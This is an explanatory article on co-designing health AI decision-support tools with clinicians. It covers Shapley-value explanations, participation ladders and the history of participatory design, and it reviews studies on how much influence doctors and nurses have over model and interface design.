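# Co-design of health AI with clinicians, and whether users must be present to be represented

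## What is co-design with clinicians, and who counts as a user?

Co-design with clinicians means that the doctors, nurses and therapists who will use a piece of medical software help engineers design it. They sketch screens, debate what the software should warn about, try out drafts and return them for changes. Researchers and health agencies now urge developers of medical AI to work this way, especially on the part of a system that explains its outputs. The practice is older than the current wave of AI, and people disagree about how much say clinicians should have, whether co-design works, and whether clinicians need to be present at all.

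Most of this software is clinical decision support, which gives clinicians advice, predictions or alerts about a particular patient. In *Clinical Decision Support*, ONC, the US government's office for health information technology, also counts simple tools such as reminders, documentation templates and order sets (ready-made bundles of tests and drugs for a given condition). AI is mostly used for prediction. The same office, publishing as ASTP, surveyed American hospitals in 2024, and 71% of those that answered had predictive AI running inside their electronic records, up from 66% a year earlier. The most common use was predicting how inpatients would fare. Of the hospitals with predictive AI, 80% had models from their records-system vendor, so the people who design an alert often don't work for the hospital that uses it.

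### A score and its reasons

In a hypothetical case, a 71-year-old woman had a bowel operation two days ago. She is at risk of sepsis, which Healthcare Brew's *Use of predictive AI in hospitals is growing* (2025) describes as an extreme and potentially deadly immune reaction to an infection. A model processes her chart every hour and now estimates her risk at 30%, compared with an average of 4% for patients on the ward.

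A nurse who sees only "30%" can do little except act on the number or ignore it. Explainable AI refers to methods and displays meant to show people why an AI system gave a certain output. One very popular method divides the difference between a baseline of 4% and this patient's 30% among the patient data the model uses. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the usual form of this method, SHAP. It is based on Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide a payoff among players who earned it together.

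Suppose the model has just two measurements, the lactate in her blood and her breathing rate. With neither, the best guess is the average, 4%. The score is 14% with lactate alone, 10% with breathing rate alone, and 30% with both. The Shapley value divides the 26 extra points between the measurements by averaging what each one adds over the possible orders. Lactate adds 10 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so it gets 15. It adds more when it comes second because, in this model, high lactate counts for more in a patient who is also breathing fast. Breathing rate adds 6 points if it comes first and 16 if it comes second, so it gets 11. Adding both shares to the average gives the full score, 4 + 15 + 11 = 30.

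For a model with M measurements, the contribution of measurement i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

Here S stands for each possible set of the other measurements, and f(S) is the expected score when only the measurements in S are known. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. Ten measurements can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so software usually estimates the result. Lundberg and Lee showed that only this way of splitting a score into a sum meets three conditions: the contributions add up to the score, a missing measurement contributes nothing, and a measurement's contribution never falls when the model changes to give it more weight.

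The nurse sees only two bars, 15 for lactate and 11 for breathing, not the algebra behind them. The bars are easy to misread. They divide up the model's score but don't establish that lactate is what is wrong with the patient or that lowering it would help her.

An X-ray is made up of pixels, with no named measurements to divide a score among. LIME, an earlier method that Lundberg and Lee fit into the same scheme, therefore divides the image into patches. The program blanks out some of the patches, filling each with the average of the pixels around it, and records how the score changes. Each patch is then coloured by its effect on the score, which produces a heatmap over the X-ray. If a second model has scored this patient's chest X-ray for pneumonia, a red area at the base of the left lung shows the doctor where the score came from, but not what mattered there, which could be an infection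 or the edge of a drainage tube.

*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) also lists other options, such as counterfactuals (the alert would not have fired if she had been breathing normally), exemplars (earlier patients who resembled her) and surrogate models (a simple model that approximates the complicated one). Developers commonly ask clinicians which to use.

The choice also has some legal weight in the United States. Software that advises health professionals is exempt from regulation as a medical device only if, among other conditions, the professional can independently review the basis for the advice. The FDA, which regulates medical devices, takes the view in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) that urgent decisions fail this condition because nobody has time to check. An alert that demands action within minutes would fail it on that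 reasoning, however good its bars are. The FDA is worried about automation bias, the human tendency to rely too heavily on automated suggestions. One result is over-reliance, which means following an AI system's advice when it is wrong.

### Who decides

Designers have several names for working with users, and the difference that matters between them is who makes the decisions.

In user-centred design, designers study and consult users but make the decisions themselves. They might shadow nurses for a week, build an alert themselves, then test it on the nurses. In co-design, users and designers create and revise proposals together. Participatory design, a tradition that began in workplaces, gives the people affected by a technology a share in decisions about it, which can include decisions about the work around it. Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*,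 observe that co-design is closely related to participatory design but typically lacks its explicit politics and focuses on a particular product.

In practice the labels are unreliable. Rambach, Gleim and colleagues (2026), in *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, define the terms separately, but found the literature on clinical AI so inconsistent that they had to search well beyond studies labelled participatory. Dullabh, Dungan and colleagues (2023), in *Methods for Involving End-users in PC CDS Co-design*, a report on patient-centred decision support for a US health research agency, list surveys, focus groups and usability tests among co-design methods, although a developer could use all three without sharing any decisions with users.

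Bratteteig and Wagner (2014), in *Design decisions and the sharing of power in PD*, break design decision-making into creating choices, selecting among them, making them concrete and evaluating the result. A doctor who picks the nicer of two screens has done some of the selecting, but whoever drew the screens created the choices and may well have settled everything important before the doctor arrived.

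Delgado and colleagues turn this into a scale with four modes. Developers can *consult* people by asking for their preferences, *include* them by letting them argue over options that somebody else drew up, or *collaborate* with them to make the candidate designs. In the fourth mode, participants *own* the process, which means they decide the outcome and have a central part in deciding how to reach it.

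The best-known ancestor of such scales is the ladder of citizen participation, which Sherry Arnstein published in 1969 with American city planning in mind. Its eight rungs run from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. Arnstein placed consultation in the middle, among the rungs she called tokenism. The word now covers any practice that involves people in form but gives them no influence on decisions. Delgado and colleagues are less severe. They describe their modes without claiming that every project should aim for ownership, though they warn that some participation can be worse than none.

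They also put four questions to any project:

- Why is participation needed? The motive may be instrumental (the product will be better) or normative (people have a right to a say in what affects them), or both.
- What is on the table?
- Who is involved?
- What form does participation take?

### One alert, designed twice

The examples below show how a hospital might develop the sepsis alert described above in two of the four modes.

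| Question | Consult | Collaborate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Why? | The team wants an explanation that doctors find clear. | The team wants an alert that fits the ward, and the hospital thinks the staff who answer it should help to shape it. |
| On what? | The layout of the explanation: bars, a ranked list or a sentence. | The layout, the measurements that go into the model, the score that sets off the alert, and who receives it. |
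| Who? | Six doctors whom the project lead knows. | Doctors and nurses from two wards, whom their colleagues picked. |
| How? | One online survey, after the engineers have finished the model. | Five workshops, the first of them before the engineers train the model, with sketches and paper mock-ups. |

In the consulting version, the doctors vote for the ranked list and the team builds it, which may be an improvement. But suppose the problem is that the alert goes to a surgeon who is in the operating theatre all morning. The survey covers only layout, and it never went to the nurses, who would have noticed. In the collaborating version, a nurse can raise the problem on the first afternoon, and the group can sketch an alert that pages the ward nurse first.

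Collaboration also gives staff only limited control. The hospital's managers may still choose among the candidate designs, and they decided to have an alert before anyone planned a workshop. If the staff owned the project, they could conclude that the ward needs another night nurse more than it needs software.

A real project may not fit neatly into one column of the table. A team might recruit participants as carefully as in the right-hand column but show them only layouts, so the four questions are worth asking separately. When Delgado and colleagues sorted 80 AI projects by this scheme, most were near the consulting end.

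### From the print shop to the ward

The idea that users should hold some of the power came from Scandinavian trade unions. Bjerknes and Bratteteig tell this history, partly as insiders, in *User Participation and Democracy* (1995). In 1970 the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union resolved at its annual meeting to examine computers from the workers' point of view. The resulting project ran from January 1971 until 1973 and produced textbooks, training courses and agreements with employers about new technology. Swedish and Danish projects followed later in the decade. All of these projects were based on the view that workers and employers had conflicting interests and that researchers had a duty to help the weaker side.

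Bargaining was not enough because the vendors still decided what there was to bargain about, so the next projects tried to design alternatives. In UTOPIA, which began in 1981 at the initiative of the Nordic graphic workers' unions, five union members worked with researchers to design computer tools for newspaper page make-up. Written system descriptions proved too abstract. Bødker, Ehn and colleagues recall in *Co-operative Design* that the group built wooden mice and a cardboard laser printer instead, and the graphic workers showed what they needed by acting out their work. A Swedish newspaper tried out a pilot installation, but the vendor ran short of money before it had a product to sell.

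The Florence project took the approach into Norwegian hospitals from 1984 to 1987. The researchers chose nursing partly because women dominated the profession, unlike the trades in the earlier projects, and partly because nurses work closely with other professions. They wanted to build computer systems based on the nurses' own professional language and skills, and they tested them on working wards. The project produced two prototypes and a small pilot system, which the ward kept using after the project formally ended. Bjerknes and Bratteteig, two of the researchers, report in *The memoirs of two survivors* that at the last evaluation meeting the nurses found the system useful but could not fully explain why. This suggests that what nurses say about their work may not be enough for someone else to represent them.

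The Florence project set out to serve one profession, but doctors and nursing assistants worked on the same wards and had to join the project group too. Bjerknes and Bratteteig concluded that no user group is homogeneous, even within a single ward. They criticize UTOPIA more strongly, arguing that it supported the graphic workers at the expense of women and unskilled men in the same trade.

The politics faded over time. In 2000, Bødker and colleagues wrote that they had become more designers than politicians, and that most developers by then gave "at least lip service" to involving users early.

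### End-users, affected persons and stand-ins

An end-user is a person who operates a system or acts on its output. The end-users of the sepsis alert are the ward nurse and the doctor on call. For other systems, an end-user could be a pharmacist or a physical therapist, both of whom the FDA counts as health care professionals. The 71-year-old woman and the daughter who will look after her at home are affected persons rather than end-users, because the output affects them but they do not operate the system.

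Definitions of "user" vary. Dullabh and colleagues count patients and carers as end-users alongside clinicians, which makes sense for their subject because patients themselves use some of the tools they have in mind. If the woman could check her own risk score on a phone, she would be an end-user of that app. It is still worth distinguishing users from the people a tool affects, because otherwise a hospital can consult its doctors and report that it has consulted "users", when the people with most at stake never heard of the project.

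Does involving clinicians in design improve the system, meaning that developers build something different, staff use it more, or patients do better? If it does, must the clinicians be there in person? A user advocate might speak on their behalf without taking the role of a clinician. A proxy user might answer in a design session as if they were an absent nurse. A more recent alternative is the simulated user, an AI model prompted or trained to answer as a user would.

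Who counts as a user depends a good deal on why clinicians are being involved. Bjerknes and Bratteteig give the three usual reasons: users know things that improve the system, people who take part form realistic expectations and resist change less, and members of an organisation have a right to share in decisions that affect their work. A well-informed stand-in could perhaps supply the knowledge, but it is harder to see how one could adjust a nurse's expectations for her. Although the right seems the most personal of the three reasons, people in democracies often exercise rights through representatives, and in the UTOPIA project five union members represented a membership of about 50,000. But those five did the job themselves and belonged to the union they spoke for. An advocate employed by the developer need not meet either condition, and an AI model meets neither.

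## How much say do clinicians get in practice?

Clinicians mostly influence how a system presents its output. Developers usually make the decisions about the model themselves, and the decision to build an AI system normally comes before any clinician joins. The evidence comes from published research projects, many of which never got past a prototype. There is less evidence about the vendor products used by most hospitals that have predictive AI.

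Rambach and colleagues published the broadest recent survey, a scoping review, in October 2026. A scoping review maps the research in a field without grading its quality. This one covers studies from 2012 to February 2026 in which clinical staff helped develop, pilot or evaluate AI-based decision support. The reviewers screened 4,318 records, read 64 papers in full and kept 37.

Only 8 of the 37 studies use the terms co-design, co-creation or participatory design. The review also included weaker forms of involvement. In several studies, clinicians mainly gave interviews, joined focus groups or did usability tests on a draft, which is closer to user-centred design. These terms seem to be more common in other digital health work. In *Co-research in the development of AI and digital health tools*, a review of 40 studies on cancer care, 55% used explicit co-design or co-creation terms, but only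 one explicitly dealt with AI.

### What clinicians can change

In more than half of the 37 studies, clinicians helped develop or revise the visual and explanatory parts of the system. In about half, they commented on the data, for instance by pointing out that routine records were incomplete or unreliable, though few projects treated data quality as a separate topic. Some clinicians also annotated training data by marking examples with the answer the model should learn to give.

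In six studies, clinicians helped identify the variables for the model. For the sepsis alert, a nurse might tell the engineers to include a patient's new confusion alongside lactate and breathing rate.

Developers mostly kept the design of the model and the algorithm to themselves. Rambach and colleagues see an unequal distribution of power here, since developers treat clinical expertise as useful for enriching data and testing screens but not for the basic assumptions. A nurse has no special insight into which type of neural network to use, but building a model also involves deciding what it should predict and what score should set off an alarm. Staff have to live with those choices and can have a view on them without understanding the algorithm. For example, if the sepsis alert goes off at 20%, staff are paged about the 71-year-old woman, whose score is 30%. If it goes off at 40%, they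 aren't paged about her, but the ward gets fewer false alarms.

Most of the projects also left fairness and bias out of their discussions with clinicians. Rambach and colleagues found only four studies in which participants directly raised such matters, including worse performance for some groups of patients and the danger of over-reliance. Nine studies explicitly address who is responsible for what when a clinician acts on the system's advice. Clinicians talked much more about trust, transparency and keeping their professional autonomy, perhaps because those topics come up naturally when doctors look at a draft screen.

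### Who chooses the explanation

If clinicians mainly influence what appears on the screen, they should have the most say over explanations. Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues (2025) examined this in *User-Centered Methods in Explainable AI Development for Hospital Clinical Decision Support*. They searched three databases in July 2024 and found 11 studies of explainable systems under development for hospitals. For each study, they noted whether clinicians took part in the requirements phase (before anyone had designed or selected the explainable model) or only once there was a prototype to test.

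Four of the 11 studies involved clinicians in the requirements phase and again later. Two of those four had only two participants in the requirements phase. For CarePre, a system for predicting diagnoses and treatment results, developers interviewed two senior doctors. In a Danish project on dangerous heart rhythms, researchers observed cardiologists at work and ran co-design workshops. The other two projects held focus groups with 7 and 21 participants.

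Two well-chosen doctors can tell a development team a great deal, but two senior doctors may not know what would help a junior doctor alone on the ward at night. Van Dort and colleagues cite earlier research in which senior and junior doctors used decision support differently. Several of the papers, including the one on CarePre, are also unclear about how the researchers recruited participants.

Four other studies focused on testing different kinds of explanation with clinicians. In one, researchers building a tool to predict deaths in paediatric intensive care made five displays and showed them to 21 doctors and nurses in focus groups. In another, the developers of a system for patients with sepsis interviewed four doctors. None of the four studies reported involving clinicians in the requirements phase, so the clinicians who compared explanations were, in Bratteteig and Wagner's terms,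 selecting among choices that developers had written rather than creating them.

Developers seem to find it easier to ask for reactions than to ask what people need. *Human-centered design and evaluation of AI-empowered clinical decision support systems* (2023) covers 20 studies, of which only five looked at users' needs. Participant numbers were modest here too, with 13 of the studies involving between 10 and 30 people.

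### Doctors, nurses and therapists

Doctors took part in at least 27 of the 37 studies that Rambach and colleagues reviewed, nurses in about 16, and therapists (such as physiotherapists and speech therapists) in 5. Van Dort and colleagues found a similar imbalance, with nurses taking part in 4 of their 11 studies.

The participants usually matched the intended end-users. Developers consult doctors most because they mostly build tools for doctors, so the imbalance starts with the decision about whose work deserves a tool. Rambach and colleagues connect this imbalance with a long-standing hierarchy in health care that ranks medical knowledge above nursing knowledge.

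Matching participants to end-users also leaves out people whose work the system changes indirectly. If the sepsis alert goes only to doctors, the ward nurse still takes the measurements it depends on and has to find a doctor when it goes off. Rambach and colleagues found that projects less often included people in such neighbouring roles. They also worry about the data, because hospital records don't always capture nurses' observations in a form that a model can use. A system that learns from those records may therefore miss that information, and a design group without nurses is less likely to notice.

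Nurses who are invited to take part may still not speak freely. One team in the review held separate walkthroughs for doctors and nurses so that hierarchy would distort their feedback less. Few of the other studies report any such precaution, and most include little about how the team dealt with differences in power.

Some projects give nurses a larger part. *Promoting User Involvement to Foster Technological Citizenship in the Digitizing Healthcare Domain* describes an AI-driven camera for monitoring patients, developed with a research nurse on the core team and ward nurses in focus groups and interviews. The nurses thought the camera could catch deterioration early but warned it might reduce their personal contact with patients. It is hard to say how common this kind of involvement is. *Nurses' Experiences Using AI in Clinical Practice*, a systematic review, found participatory design processes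 sparsely reported in the studies it covers.

### The same pattern outside medicine

Medicine is not unusual in any of this. Delgado and colleagues drew their 80 projects from many fields, including health care, education, public services and content moderation. Their 2023 paper is now dated, but it remains a useful comparison because they counted separately what participants could influence and how long they stayed involved.

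| What the projects reported | Projects out of 80 |
| --- | --- |
| Participants shaped the user interface, which includes explanations | 80 |
| Participants had input into the model, such as its variables or alarm threshold | 8 |
| The team involved participants in order to shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Participants could rule out AI as the solution | 0 |
| The team met the same participants more than once | 18 |
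| Community members took part throughout the project | 3 |

Of the 80 projects, 68 asked people about their preferences or values through surveys, interviews, role-play and similar methods, and 57 of those did so only once. Project leads picked the participants in 74 of the 80 projects, and one interviewee summed up the recruiting method as "just talk to some of your friends".

The zero in the table shows that participants did not decide whether to use AI in the projects that went ahead. It can't show that nobody ever turns AI down, because Delgado and colleagues searched for papers about the design of an AI system. If a group of nurses had persuaded a hospital to hire another nurse instead, there would have been no AI system to write about, and the search would have missed them.

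### Involvement that nobody wrote down

These figures describe only what authors chose to publish. A paper on a new prediction model may have room for only one paragraph about the months of conversation that preceded it. Rambach and colleagues therefore recorded missing details as "not reported" rather than assuming that nothing had happened. Van Dort and colleagues warn that some teams may have involved clinicians earlier but never published it, or published it elsewhere.

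An earlier review by Schwartz, Moy and colleagues found little clinician involvement in the design of predictive tools for hospitals. Critics objected that it overlooked clinicians who helped to lead projects and co-wrote the papers. In a 2021 letter, *Response to: Looking for clinician involvement under the wrong lamp post*, the reviewers conceded that they should have consistently described involvement as "not widely reported instead of not widely practiced". But they did not accept that having clinical co-authors was enough. They argued that a doctor who now spends all her time on research or management can't provide the same expertise as one who is still practising and will use the tool. Unless a paper explains what its clinical authors did, readers can't tell which kind of doctor was involved.

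One reason clinicians' involvement goes unreported is that the standard checklists don't call for it. Evans, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare practitioner involvement in data-driven clinical decision support development and evaluation*, examined 32 sets of guidance on how to develop, evaluate, report or appraise these systems. Nine contain no recommendations about practitioners. Among the reporting checklists, which list what a paper should include, only four call for information about clinicians as users. None treats clinicians as experts who contribute to the work, so a team could follow these checklists fully without reporting whether a nurse had helped to choose the variables.

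The sample is also biased in the other direction, toward projects with some participation. Rambach and colleagues excluded ten of the papers they read in full because they found no participatory element, and a search like theirs would rarely find systems that engineers built alone. The share of medical AI that clinicians co-design is therefore probably lower than 8 out of 37. The reviews' counts can't simply be added together, because some projects, such as CarePre, appear in more than one review.

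Some of the missing early conversations may well have happened but gone unreported. Underreporting explains clinicians' lack of influence over the model less convincingly, because a team that had let nurses decide what the model should predict would have had good reason to say so. Interviews also suggest that participation really is limited. Delgado and colleagues spoke to 12 researchers and practitioners from the projects in their collection, who described having to scale back their plans for involving people.

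### Why participation stays shallow

Time is the most obvious obstacle. Of the 37 studies that Rambach and colleagues reviewed, 16 report time or organisational constraints. A nurse can't easily leave the ward for an afternoon workshop unless someone covers her patients, and if she works nights, she would have to attend when she should be asleep.

Some teams worked around clinical schedules by shortening the sessions or letting staff respond when they had time. This keeps staff involved but probably narrows what they can contribute. A doctor who fills in a form between patients can report that a chart is confusing, but she is less likely to question whether the ward needs it, and she can't hear whether a nurse disagrees.

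Only five of the studies report paying participants or giving them protected time (working hours that the employer reserves for the project). Rambach and colleagues argue that without such support, participation may favour professions with more control over their time and closer links to research. This could partly explain why doctors outnumber nurses, although the review doesn't test it.

Researchers also face constraints. Delgado and colleagues interviewed people from several fields, only two of whom worked on health care, but their difficulties would be familiar in a university hospital. One academic had set up a project lasting several years, hoping that funding would come later. Others had to fit their work into university semesters or publish quickly. Interviewees in companies had to justify participation against targets set by senior management. One industry researcher admitted that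 "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", and thought this was still better than nothing. In two hours, a group of nurses could compare some screens, but they would hardly have time to learn what a model can do and then propose a different one.

The problem is worse when clinicians join late, because many changes take a lot of work by then. Evans and colleagues quote British government guidance that describes having to retrofit clinical input late in development as a "common pitfall". Suppose a nurse proposes adding confusion to the sepsis model after the engineers have trained it. The engineers would have to find out whether past records contain it in a usable form, then retrain and retest the model, whereas changing the order of the bars might take an afternoon. Clinicians who join late can therefore end up discussing layout, even if nobody meant to limit them to it.

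When a hospital buys a finished product, its clinicians almost inevitably become involved late. In *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, an interview study in cancer care, most participants said that health professionals had limited opportunities to help design the tools they ended up using. Some had no involvement, while others gave feedback when a tool needed changes during validation or after their institution had started using it. But one participant met regularly with the vendor's product developers, who asked for a clinical perspective on their questions.

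Official standards don't necessarily push vendors to involve clinicians sooner. NICE, which assesses treatments and health technologies for the health service in England, recommends that developers show that relevant professionals took part in design, development or testing. But Evans and colleagues point out that developers can also meet the recommendation by showing that such professionals support the product's deployment, even if those professionals had no part in designing it.

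## What do clinicians know that developers cannot supply themselves?

People who want clinicians involved from the start usually believe that developers have things to learn from clinicians, and obligations to them, before the product is finished. If neither were true, it would be enough to ask clinicians to endorse the finished product, as the NICE recommendation allows.

One argument for involving clinicians in design is that they know things about their work that developers don't know to ask about, so a system that developers design alone will be worse. The other is that, in fairness, people who must work with a system and answer for its errors should have a say in it, whether or not their say improves the product. The encyclopedia entry *Participatory Design* lists both motives for the participatory design tradition and puts empowering users ahead of building systems that suit them.

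The knowledge and fairness arguments for involving clinicians lead to different practices. A team that wants knowledge can stop asking once further clinicians tell it nothing new, and five observant nurses may be enough. If the aim is fairness, a nurse still has a claim to be involved even when she has nothing new to add. The knowledge argument would fail if developers could find the same facts in a textbook, but the fairness argument would still hold.

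### What the knowledge argument assumes

To show that clinicians must take part themselves, the knowledge argument needs four things to be true:

- Clinicians know things that should change the design.
- Developers don't already know them.
- Clinicians can get this knowledge across, by telling developers or by showing them.
- No cheaper source, such as published research, would do instead.

Almost everyone agrees that clinicians have relevant knowledge, but it is less certain that developers can get it only from them. A team could get good advice from clinicians that it might also have read somewhere.

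### A brain-haemorrhage tool in Zurich

Bienefeld, Boss and colleagues (2023) provide the most detailed evidence in *Solving the explainable AI conundrum by bridging clinicians’ needs and developers’ goals*. They followed the design of one tool in an intensive care unit at University Hospital Zurich from October 2020 to December 2021. For patients with a brain haemorrhage from a burst aneurysm, the tool predicts whether part of the brain will run short of blood within the next 48 hours, a complication called delayed cerebral ischaemia. It averages the scores of two models, one based on facts that doctors know at admission, such as the patient's age and the severity of the bleed, and the other on blood results, which change throughout the stay.

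The researchers surveyed 95 doctors and nurses online, then held a 90-minute focus group with three clinicians and three developers. A senior doctor in the focus group said these patients can get worse very quickly, so staff would have only minutes to decide whether a high score made sense. The team therefore built a prototype with a quick overview and further detail for anyone who had time. It used Shapley bars, like those on the sepsis alert, for the admission facts and a heatmap for the blood results. The heatmap had one lane per measurement, coloured by how much that measurement was adding to the risk at each moment. Seven clinicians then commented aloud on the prototype as they looked at it.

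Developers and clinicians wanted explanations for different purposes. The developers thought clinicians "must be able to understand what the model is doing", and designed the heatmap to show them. One senior doctor read the overall score and the bars without trouble but gave up on the heatmap: "I don't need to know all this, I am not a mathematician." The doctor wanted to know whether the result made clinical sense. If the risk was high on 30 November, the doctor wanted to know what the staff did that day, whether they ordered a scan, and whether the patient developed the complication. The doctor also wanted to know whether mannitol, a drug that lowers pressure inside the skull, would reduce the risk. Bienefeld and colleagues call the developers' goal model interpretability and the clinicians' goal clinical plausibility.

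The two groups also relied on different evidence. The developers trusted the data, because the model had picked out the factors that predicted best. Clinicians treated the score as one piece of evidence among several and gave more weight to examining the patient. One doctor pointed out that the tool "cannot see, hear, or touch the patient", so it would miss that a patient could no longer move an arm. A more junior doctor wanted to be able to enter such findings and see how they combined with the other data. That request involves the model's inputs, which developers normally choose themselves, as well as its interface.

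Finally, the developers hoped machine learning would find unknown patterns, while the clinicians said they would trust it only if it relied on established medical knowledge. One doctor accepted the standard grades of bleeding, which studies have linked to the complication, but suspected a random correlation when a high white blood cell count raised the score. Another had the same doubt about creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, but then wondered, "what if the machine was indeed correct?"

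The clinicians were not simply right in these disagreements, since a tool that is only allowed to confirm what doctors already believe loses much of its value. The question about mannitol is also difficult because the model had learned only correlations. Lowering a value on the screen would lower the score without showing that treatment would help the patient, and Bienefeld and colleagues worried that clinicians might take the lower score as evidence that it would. A good design needed both the doctor's knowledge of which question mattered at the bedside and the developers' knowledge that their model couldn't answer it. This is a reason for the two groups to work together instead of one handing the other a list of requests.

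### How much the Zurich study can bear

The study covers one hospital and one tool. Just four people represent the developers in each contrast: a data scientist, a product designer and two software engineers. A team that included a former nurse might have produced quite different contrasts.

The number of participants is also less impressive than it seems. The abstract refers to "112 developers and clinicians co-designing" the explanations, but 112 is the sum of 95 survey responses, 6 focus group participants and 11 interviews, so anyone who took part in two of these would be counted twice. With only four developers, there could be as few as 99 separate people, and at least 81 of the clinicians only answered the survey. The three differences come mainly from the interviews.

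Bienefeld and colleagues conclude that clinicians found Shapley values unhelpful, but the doctor they quote at length was happy with the Shapley bars and rejected only the heatmap. It seems safer to conclude only that a display of how contributions shifted over time did not help these doctors judge a score.

The unhelpful display came out of a co-design project, which is more awkward for supporters of the method. Before anyone drew the heatmap, the researchers had surveyed nearly the whole unit and asked the focus group what information would make the tool more explainable. Clinicians agreed then that explanations mattered and rated their intention to use the tool at 6.4 out of 7 on average. They changed their view of this kind of explanation only when they saw one.

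The team found the problem while the tool was still a prototype, which could count as a success. But they found it by having seven people think aloud while looking at a draft, a standard usability test that user-centred design would include anyway. The study is therefore better evidence for showing clinicians something concrete than for sharing decisions with them. It also weakens the assumption that clinicians can tell developers what they need. Like the nurses in the Florence project, who could not fully explain why their system was useful, the Zurich clinicians had knowledge that asking alone did not bring out.

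### Why a form is missing

A Dutch project is a clearer case of something developers could hardly have worked out alone. *Developing a Suicide Risk Prediction Algorithm* (Hummel, Lorenz-Artz and colleagues, 2026) describes how a mental health institution in Eindhoven built a model from its own patient records. Clinicians expected the best predictors to come from a suicide prevention questionnaire, which staff were supposed to complete at least once a year for every patient. The data scientists found a recent one in only 22% of cases.

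The clinicians suspected that their colleagues often filled in the form only when they were already worried about a patient. If so, a completed form partly records staff concern, and a model that depended on it would learn mostly about patients whose risk somebody had already noticed. Nothing in the database would reveal this, so a developer might treat the other 78% as ordinary missing data.

The clinicians also helped interpret the outcome the model was supposed to predict. Two registers in the same institution gave different numbers of suicide incidents, and the medical director's office explained that its own register included only severe ones. The clinical experts thought even the full total looked too low, and suspected that staff under-reported milder incidents. In some of those cases it is unclear whether the patient intended to die or was harming themselves to relieve distress, so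 a better database would not have settled which incidents to count.

Here too, the clinicians' knowledge was incomplete. They valued the questionnaire highly but were less familiar with the problem of training a model on an unrepresentative sample, which the data scientists recognised. Hummel and colleagues mostly heard the clinicians' views through the development team, and the institution has not yet put the model into clinical use. Still, the example is persuasive because the clinicians contributed more than interface preferences: they knew how the data came about, and that affected whether the model would work.

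### What developers know already

Developers already know some of what clinicians need from AI tools. In *Developer Insights into Designing AI-Based Computer Perception Tools* (2025), developers said that clinicians need quick summaries for busy settings and more detail for complex cases. They also thought an output should show which observations mattered most and lead to something a clinician could do for that particular patient. Clinicians say much the same in interviews, so a team would learn little from a workshop that produced only this list.

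Mingels (2026), in *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts about what users should know. The two groups largely agreed. Both wanted clinicians to know which patients a model had learned from, how well it performed in terms that are meaningful in practice, and where it should not be used. The AI experts raised the balance of different groups in the training data before they saw an example. Clinicians recognised its importance when they read the example, though they found the wording too technical.

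The AI experts thought the safest course was to lock the software so that it would refuse to make predictions for patients outside its intended range, but some clinicians thought they should decide for themselves whether to use it for those patients. One pointed out that some people in their sixties function like someone over 80, while some 72-year-olds do better than their age suggests. Opinions on pop-up warnings were also mixed, because clinicians expected their colleagues to tire of them or not read them.

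The experts could have predicted the complaint about pop-ups, which is familiar from other hospital software. The argument over locking, however, is only partly about facts, such as how well age reflects a patient's condition. It is also about who has the authority to make an exception, which more research on what users know won't settle.

The AI experts admitted that they could not write a model's limitations and warnings with only a developer's background. One explained that a developer without much clinical experience would struggle to judge what was critical. This admission counts for more than the same remark from a doctor, who might be expected to think doctors indispensable.

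Mingels also gives a reason not to rely on clinicians alone. Many of the clinicians interviewed seemed to lack an in-depth understanding of AI, which may have limited how well they could explain their needs. Clinicians were also hard to recruit. Of the 26 invited, eight took part and eight others said they had no time. The experts had all worked in health care AI for at least two years, so the agreement between the groups may partly reflect what clinicians had already taught them.

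### Does a published gap still need new users?

The Zurich findings are now in the literature. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, for example, repeats all three differences and the figure of 112 as an account of how developers and clinicians think. A developer can read in a few minutes that clinicians care about plausibility, so it is fair to ask why the next team should take nurses off a ward to hear it again.

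*Meaningful Transparency for Clinicians* (Schor, Kallina and colleagues, 2024) comes close to testing this. Ten gynaecologists at an Amsterdam hospital, in four teams, sorted cards printed with 28 recommendations for explaining AI, drawn from three literature reviews. They did so while considering a model that marks ovarian cancer on scans. Two teams put 11 recommendations aside as less relevant. The group then arranged its categories on a wall, placing *why* the tool exists above *how* it works. They added a category, evaluation, which covers proof that the tool is worth having and what happens to patients. They also wanted much of this information before the tool arrived in their clinic, when an explanation of a single output would not yet exist. Interviews with six gynaecologists, five of them new to the study, supported these priorities.

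This result is weaker evidence against designing from the literature than it seems, because the test was a hard one. Sixteen of the 28 cards, including three of the four that both teams rejected, came from a review that was not specifically about medicine. Other cards did mention a system's purpose and how it fits into clinical work, but did not indicate that these should come first. The gynaecologists were also not entirely consistent. Two teams set aside the advice to personalise explanations, yet personalisation is among the four priorities that Schor and colleagues recommend. Most participants had little experience of AI, so their priorities could change after a few months of using a tool.

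The opposite risk is that a developer applies a published finding too literally. Someone who read that the Zurich clinicians found Shapley values unhelpful might leave them out of the next tool. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026), 15 German cardiovascular professionals compared three explanations of the same warning about worsening heart failure. Twelve ranked a Shapley bar chart above both a table of counterfactuals and a short rule based on two blood values.

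Other studies found similar preferences. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026), 39 American nurses and doctors assessed explanations for five synthetic patients. Explanations that divide a score among its causes did best on trust, understanding and influence. Ten Italian clinicians in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* also favoured Shapley charts for their simplicity, though views varied by specialty. The 11 Dutch clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians' Voice* (Röber, Goedhart and Birbil, 2024) tended to like these charts too, but one found their simplicity "not believable" for complex decisions.

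The contradiction with Zurich is smaller than it first appears, since the doctor quoted there had no objection to a plain bar chart. The German results even support the finding about plausibility. Ten of the 15 participants said that the bars agreed with their own clinical reasoning. One cardiologist was pleased to see NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, at the top because that "matches what I would have guessed". In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, 14 Australian critical-care experts similarly valued explanations that were clear, plausible and actionable. What carries over from Zurich is the question that clinicians ask of an explanation, not their verdict on a particular chart. (None of this establishes that the favourite explanation is the safest one, since an explanation that clinicians like can still mislead them.)

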